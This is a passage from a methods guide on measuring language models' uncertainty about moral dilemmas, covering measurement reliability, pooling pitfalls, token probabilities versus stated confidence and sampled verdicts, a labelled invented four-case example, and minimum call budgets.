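Reliability is the share of the variance between cases that comes from real differences. The rest is error, which adds to each measure's variance but, if the errors are independent, not to the covariance between measures. Error therefore shrinks the correlation:

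observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁R₂)

With reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, two measures of exactly the same thing would correlate at about √(0.6 × 0.7) = 0.65. An observed correlation of 0.45 would then correspond to a true correlation of about 0.69. Someone who didn't know the reliabilities might see 0.45 and conclude that the measures have little in common.

*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) gives an idea of how many runs this takes. It measured how irrelevant text affected models' answers to each question, using 20 runs with the text and 20 without. Estimates from two halves of the runs correlated at 0.73 on average on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, and at 0.50 on a more difficult exam. These figures imply reliabilities of about 0.84 and 0.67 for the full set of runs. The effects in one model barely correlated with those in another. Noise couldn't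 explain this on MMLU-Pro, where reliability was at least 0.75 for every model, so a true correlation of 0.30 would still have appeared as at least 0.22.

A token probability has almost no sampling error, so its correlation with a noisy measure is limited only by the square root of that measure's reliability. It can therefore correlate more strongly with half of the noisy data than the two halves correlate with each other. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) tested how well models could rank survey questions by how much people's answers differed with ideology. Two halves of the human sample correlated with each other at 0.35, while one model's predictions correlated with a half-sample at 0.47.

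Repeatability within one form isn't enough, however, because a token probability can be identical on every call and still change completely when the wording changes. Two split-half figures are therefore worth reporting. One puts different runs of the same forms in each half and estimates sampling noise. The other puts different wordings in each half and estimates how far the measure generalises.

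Reliability also depends on the cases, because if a model is certain about nearly all of them, there are few real differences to measure. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026), Gemma 3 27B gave the same answer every time on about 90 percent of questions, while Olmo 3.1 32B and Mistral 3.2 24B did so on only 20 to 30 percent. A correlation for Gemma would depend almost entirely on the remaining tenth. Moral questions probably present the same problem. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* scored how often answers fell near an even split, and the Claude 4.5 and GPT models scored 0.2 or less, compared with 0.6 for people.

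### Correlating within each model

Pooling several models can create agreement between measures that exists in none of the models. Suppose entropy and stated confidence are unrelated within each of two models. One model averages 0.2 bits of entropy and a confidence of 95, and the other averages 0.7 bits and 75. Within each model, the standard deviations are 0.1 bits and 5 points. The pooled correlation is −0.83, even though confidence doesn't help predict entropy within either model.

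Pooling the models can also hide agreement between the measures. Suppose the correlation between stated confidence and entropy is −0.6 in both models, so that higher confidence goes with lower entropy. If one model's average entropy is 0.2 bits higher than the other's and its average stated confidence is 6 points higher, the pooled correlation is zero.

A measure's published reliability for comparing models doesn't show that it can reliably compare questions. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) tested how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones in 33 models. Across models, overall scores on one half of the questions correlated at 0.87 with scores on the other half. But within a typical model, scores across six subject areas correlated at only 0.16 between the two halves.

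The same caution applies to pooling stages of a task. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) found in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that pooling all stages hid overconfidence that appeared only late in long tasks. The agents' stated confidence also did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of steps taken. A study of moral questions needs a similarly simple baseline, such as the length of the story.

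Researchers should therefore calculate the correlation separately for each model and report a confidence interval. With 120 cases, a correlation of 0.40 has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.24 to 0.54, which is too wide to reveal small differences between measures.

### Results from factual questions

Researchers usually compare measures on factual questions by how well each separates right answers from wrong ones. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, show how much the result depends on the procedure. They took answers and stated confidences from five open models on four sets of questions, then kept both fixed while changing the prompt under which they measured the probability of the answer's tokens.

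Token probabilities computed after the question alone ranked a right answer above a wrong one 57 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for stated confidence. When computed after the prompt that had produced the answer, token probabilities did so 76 percent of the time. Changing the prompt clearly reversed which measure did better in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. Most of the effect came from the instruction, and little came from where the answer began.

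The effect was much smaller when models chose a letter from listed options, averaging about 4 percentage points and never reversing the ranking. This is reassuring for two-option dilemmas, but the experimenter should still measure the probability in the prompt that produces the verdict.

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, compared models' stated confidence with their token probabilities. On MMLU-Pro, five small models' stated confidence was on average 25 to 60 percentage points above their token probabilities and 60 to 78 points above their accuracy. On four easier tests, the two measures showed no consistent gap in calibration.

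Two measures can differ in level and still identify the same questions as uncertain. If stated confidence were always 40 points above token probability, the two would correlate perfectly. An experimenter should therefore report levels and correlations separately.

Missing ratings can also distort the comparison, because averaging whatever ratings are available would compare the measures on different questions. With one paraphrase of the prompt, Mistral 7B gave a readable confidence rating in less than 5 percent of replies on three of the five tests, though it usually gave one with most other prompts.

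*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* may be the most useful factual study for moral work, because it also tests whether a measure predicts what a model does. Four models first had to answer 1,000 four-option questions. The researchers recorded the token probability of each answer and, in a separate call, the model's stated confidence. They then gave the models the same questions with an option to abstain.

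Token probability and stated confidence had a correlation of about 0.3 to 0.4. Correcting for measurement error would raise a correlation of 0.35 to only 0.50, even if the reliability of both measures were as low as 0.7. In all four models, adding either measure to the other improved predictions of abstention. Stated confidence was worse than token probability at identifying correct answers. For GPT-4o, raising token confidence by 10 percentage points lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points.

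The researchers also changed Gemma 3 27B's activations along a direction associated with confidence. The abstention rate fell from 66.5 percent at the strongest low-confidence setting to 7.0 percent at the strongest high-confidence setting, so confidence, or something closely tied to it, affects abstention.

In this study, the researchers rescaled token probabilities using questions with known answers. This improved their predictions of abstention, but the step wouldn't transfer directly to moral questions. With two options, this kind of rescaling can't change the order of the cases, so it isn't needed for rank correlations.

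### What carries over without an answer key

The practical lessons about prompts, missing replies and pooling also apply to moral questions, since none of them depends on knowing which answers are right. Rankings of measures by how well they detect errors transfer poorly. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) asked models whether their own answers were true. For Qwen 7B, this check ranked right answers above wrong ones 89 percent of the time on science questions, compared with 56 percent for a length-adjusted token probability. On questions about common misconceptions, the figures were 67 and 59 percent, and for some smaller models the check did worse than the token probability.

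Rankings also change when a question has several good answers. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) wrote matched sets of questions with one valid answer, with several, and with a missing detail that made them ambiguous. One question with several valid answers asks for either of the two main factions in the English Civil War. They scored 16 measures by how well each could be used to choose which answers to reject, where 0 is as good as random rejection and 1 is perfect.

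| Measure | One valid answer | Several valid answers |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.580 | 0.417 |

Stated confidence went from one of the best measures to the worst. A dilemma with two defensible verdicts is more like the questions in the right-hand column, so success on ordinary factual questions is weak evidence that stated confidence will work on such dilemmas.

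*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that even combined, the measures it tested didn't distinguish uncertainty caused by ambiguous questions from uncertainty caused by gaps in a model's knowledge. Part of the difficulty, according to *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026), is that two readings of an ambiguous question can lead to the same answer, and a question with only one reading can still get varied answers. For example, "help her die" could mean stopping treatment or giving a lethal drug, but a model that refuses both would look certain however it read the question.

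*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) tests confidence measures without an answer key. A measure should give the same confidence when the instruction is reworded or the answer is paraphrased, but a different confidence when the answer's meaning changes. The paper calls this last property sensitivity and scores it by comparing the confidence gaps between answers that differ in meaning with the gaps between equivalent answers.

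On two of the datasets, stated confidence scored 1.00 and 0.98 for stability when answers were paraphrased, but only 0.03 and 0.07 for sensitivity. The probability that a model gave to its answer being true was more sensitive, at 0.18 and 0.25. Stability alone is easy to achieve, since a model that always reports a confidence of 90 is stable. In a simulation, a measure that reflected the difficulty of each question and ignored the answer still ranked right answers above wrong ones 83 percent of the time.

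The earlier check of showing the model each verdict in turn can serve as a sensitivity test on moral questions. The two ratings should be far apart in a clear case and close in an evenly balanced one, so a low sensitivity score is a fault only if it persists in clear cases.

Moral questions can also differ unexpectedly from factual ones. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, models moved readily towards views close to their own but resisted distant ones. When the researchers repeated the test on 17 factual items, three of the four models showed no significant effect of distance. Findings from factual questions therefore need to be tested separately on moral cases.

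### Four cases side by side

The following results are invented. One open reasoning model answers four questions. "The verdict" means the one named at the top of each column. The experimenter runs each question 20 times in each option order, reads the answer-token probability after every chain of thought, and then asks the model how confident it is in the verdict. The experimenter then does two more sets of 20 runs, each split between the two orders, adding an "undecided" option in one set and removing a main reason for the verdict in the other.

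| Measure | Break a lunch promise to take an injured stranger to hospital | Repair the burial ground instead of funding counselling | Tell a friend about a partner's secret debts | Help the dying mother |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the verdict when it is listed first | 20 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Gives the verdict when it is listed second | 20 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
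| Pooled entropy (bits) | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Part due to option order (bits) | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| Average answer-token entropy after a chain (bits) | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Average stated confidence | 95 | 55 | 90 | 90 |
| Chooses "undecided" when offered | 0 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Gives the verdict after a main reason is removed | 1 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

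**The model shows little uncertainty about the lunch promise.** It helps the stranger in all 40 runs, is nearly certain of its verdict after each chain of reasoning, and never chooses "undecided". When the stranger isn't injured, it keeps the promise almost every time, so it isn't just favouring strangers. Even with 40 identical verdicts, the model could reach a different one up to about 7 percent of the time.

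**The model looks torn on the charity case.** Its answers split about evenly whichever option comes first, and it is still close to 50/50 when it finishes reasoning. It states low confidence and usually chooses the undecided option. Removing the promise to the families moves it firmly towards counselling, so the promise evidently affects its answers. The next step would be the small-improvement and paired-case tests, because the table can't show whether the even split comes from conflicting values, options the model rates as equal, or a mixture of imitated characters.

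**The friend's case shows position bias.** Its pooled entropy is the same as the charity case's, but the model nearly always chooses whichever option is listed first. Removing the fact that the debts are in the friend's name changes nothing. The model may still have a view that the bias hides, so the experimenter should ask for advice without listing options.

**In the mother's case, the model is confident within each run, but its answer varies between runs.** After any one chain, it gives its chosen answer a probability of about 0.99 and states a confidence of 90, yet half the chains end the other way. The split is the same in both orders, so position isn't the cause. Removing the mother's pain makes the model refuse almost every time. The next step would be to sample continuations from different openings.

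Across these four cases, pooled entropy and stated confidence correlate at only −0.45, although neither is very noisy. They disagree because each confidence rating is about the verdict of one chain in one option order, while the entropy covers the verdicts from all chains and option orders. A low correlation that remains after correcting for reliability can therefore help show where the spread in verdicts comes from.

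### How the measures perform

A good measure should be higher for ambiguous cases, give stable results, predict later flips and respond to relevant reasons. An experimenter can also test the last of these without an answer key, by varying one reason in steps. For example, the charity's money could pay for 5, 10, 20, 40, 80 or 160 places in counselling. If the model chooses to repair the burial ground when the alternative is 5 places and to fund counselling when it is 160, its measured uncertainty should peak near the number at which its verdict changes.

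**Sampled verdicts** are the best-supported measure on moral questions. Their entropy was higher for ambiguous MoralChoice scenarios in most models, and it modestly predicted flips in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study. The measure also works with reasoning models and becomes more stable with every extra run. But it requires the most compute, and entropy can't show a leaning that never produces a minority verdict.

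**Answer-token probabilities** take little compute and can reveal a weak minority verdict that 20 runs would miss. *Investigating Human-Aligned Large Language Model Uncertainty* (Moore, Watson and colleagues, 2025) found that entropy over the most likely tokens tended to match how uncertain groups of people were. Some of the measures that matched people well did so less closely in larger models, and combining several measures reduced this dependence on size. For a single-token verdict, token probabilities should predict flips about as well as sampling does. After a long chain of thought, they are close to useless unless the experimenter averages them over many chains.

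**Stated confidence** falls when a question is ambiguous, but often only slightly. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), which used models to mark students' work, Claude Haiku's average confidence was 0.91 when human markers agreed and 0.83 when they were split. Gemini Lite's was 0.99 and 0.98. The ratings are repeatable partly because they vary so little, and there is little evidence on whether they predict when a moral verdict will flip. However, adding them to token probabilities improves predictions of abstention.

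Asking a model what share of people would choose each option is a separate measurement from sampling its own verdicts. Across 120 comparisons, Ni and colleagues found that models' written distributions predicted annotator disagreement better than sampled answers did, while sampled answers better predicted the majority label. A written distribution is therefore the better choice for estimating human disagreement, but it doesn't replace sampled verdicts as a measure of the model's own uncertainty.

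**Confident wording** is the weakest measure. *MetaFaith* (2025) found that models often wrote highly decisive answers even when they were very uncertain. Decisiveness correlated only weakly with confidence, even when the prompt asked the models to express uncertainty.

**Changes across question forms** are more useful for diagnosis than for ranking cases by indecision. *Beyond Sycophancy* used a seven-point scale and found that the most likely answer stayed the same across three wordings in only 50 to 75 percent of sampled dilemmas, depending on the model. Yet the order of the dilemmas along the scale hardly changed, with rank correlations of at least 0.87, so a model's overall leaning can be stable even when its exact answer changes.

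An undecided option is informative when a model chooses it for contested cases but not for clear ones. Many models almost never choose it, so not choosing it is little evidence that a model is certain. Probes for moral conflict have correlated only modestly with entropy, and they need too much validation to belong in a minimum set of measures.

### A minimum set of measurements

The number of calls depends mainly on whether one call can reveal the probabilities of both verdicts. These are the smallest sets that would distinguish the four cases above, per question:

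| Measurement | Direct answers with token probabilities | No token probabilities, or a reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts in two wordings and both orders | 4 | 40 (ten per form) |
| Full written replies, to check the answer letter | 10 | None, as the runs above provide them |
| Confidence in each verdict, shown separately | 2 | 2 |
| The same four forms with a main reason removed | 4 | 20 (five per form) |
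| **Total calls** | **20** | **62** |

For an open reasoning model, the experimenter can also save the answer-token probability at the end of each run without making extra calls. If the written replies in the left-hand column contradict the letters, the procedure in the right-hand column is safer, even for a direct-answer model.

Sixty-two calls give only a rough picture. When the verdicts split almost evenly, a share estimated from 40 of them has a 95 percent margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Removing a reason would have to change the share by about 27 points before the experimenter could be confident that the change wasn't due to chance. Two confidence ratings are too few to estimate their reliability, so an experimenter whose conclusion depends on them should use the fuller design.

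Ten new conversations, five in each order, are enough for someone who only wants to check one piece of advice. An evenly split model would give ten identical verdicts only about 0.2 percent of the time, and strong position bias would be obvious. Even after ten matching verdicts, the model could still have up to about a 26 percent chance of giving a different one.

An efficient way to test a large set of questions is to run each one ten times, then do more runs on those with mixed verdicts. The final estimate for those questions should use only the new runs. These questions were selected because their first ten runs looked divided, so including the first ten would make the model seem less decided than it is.
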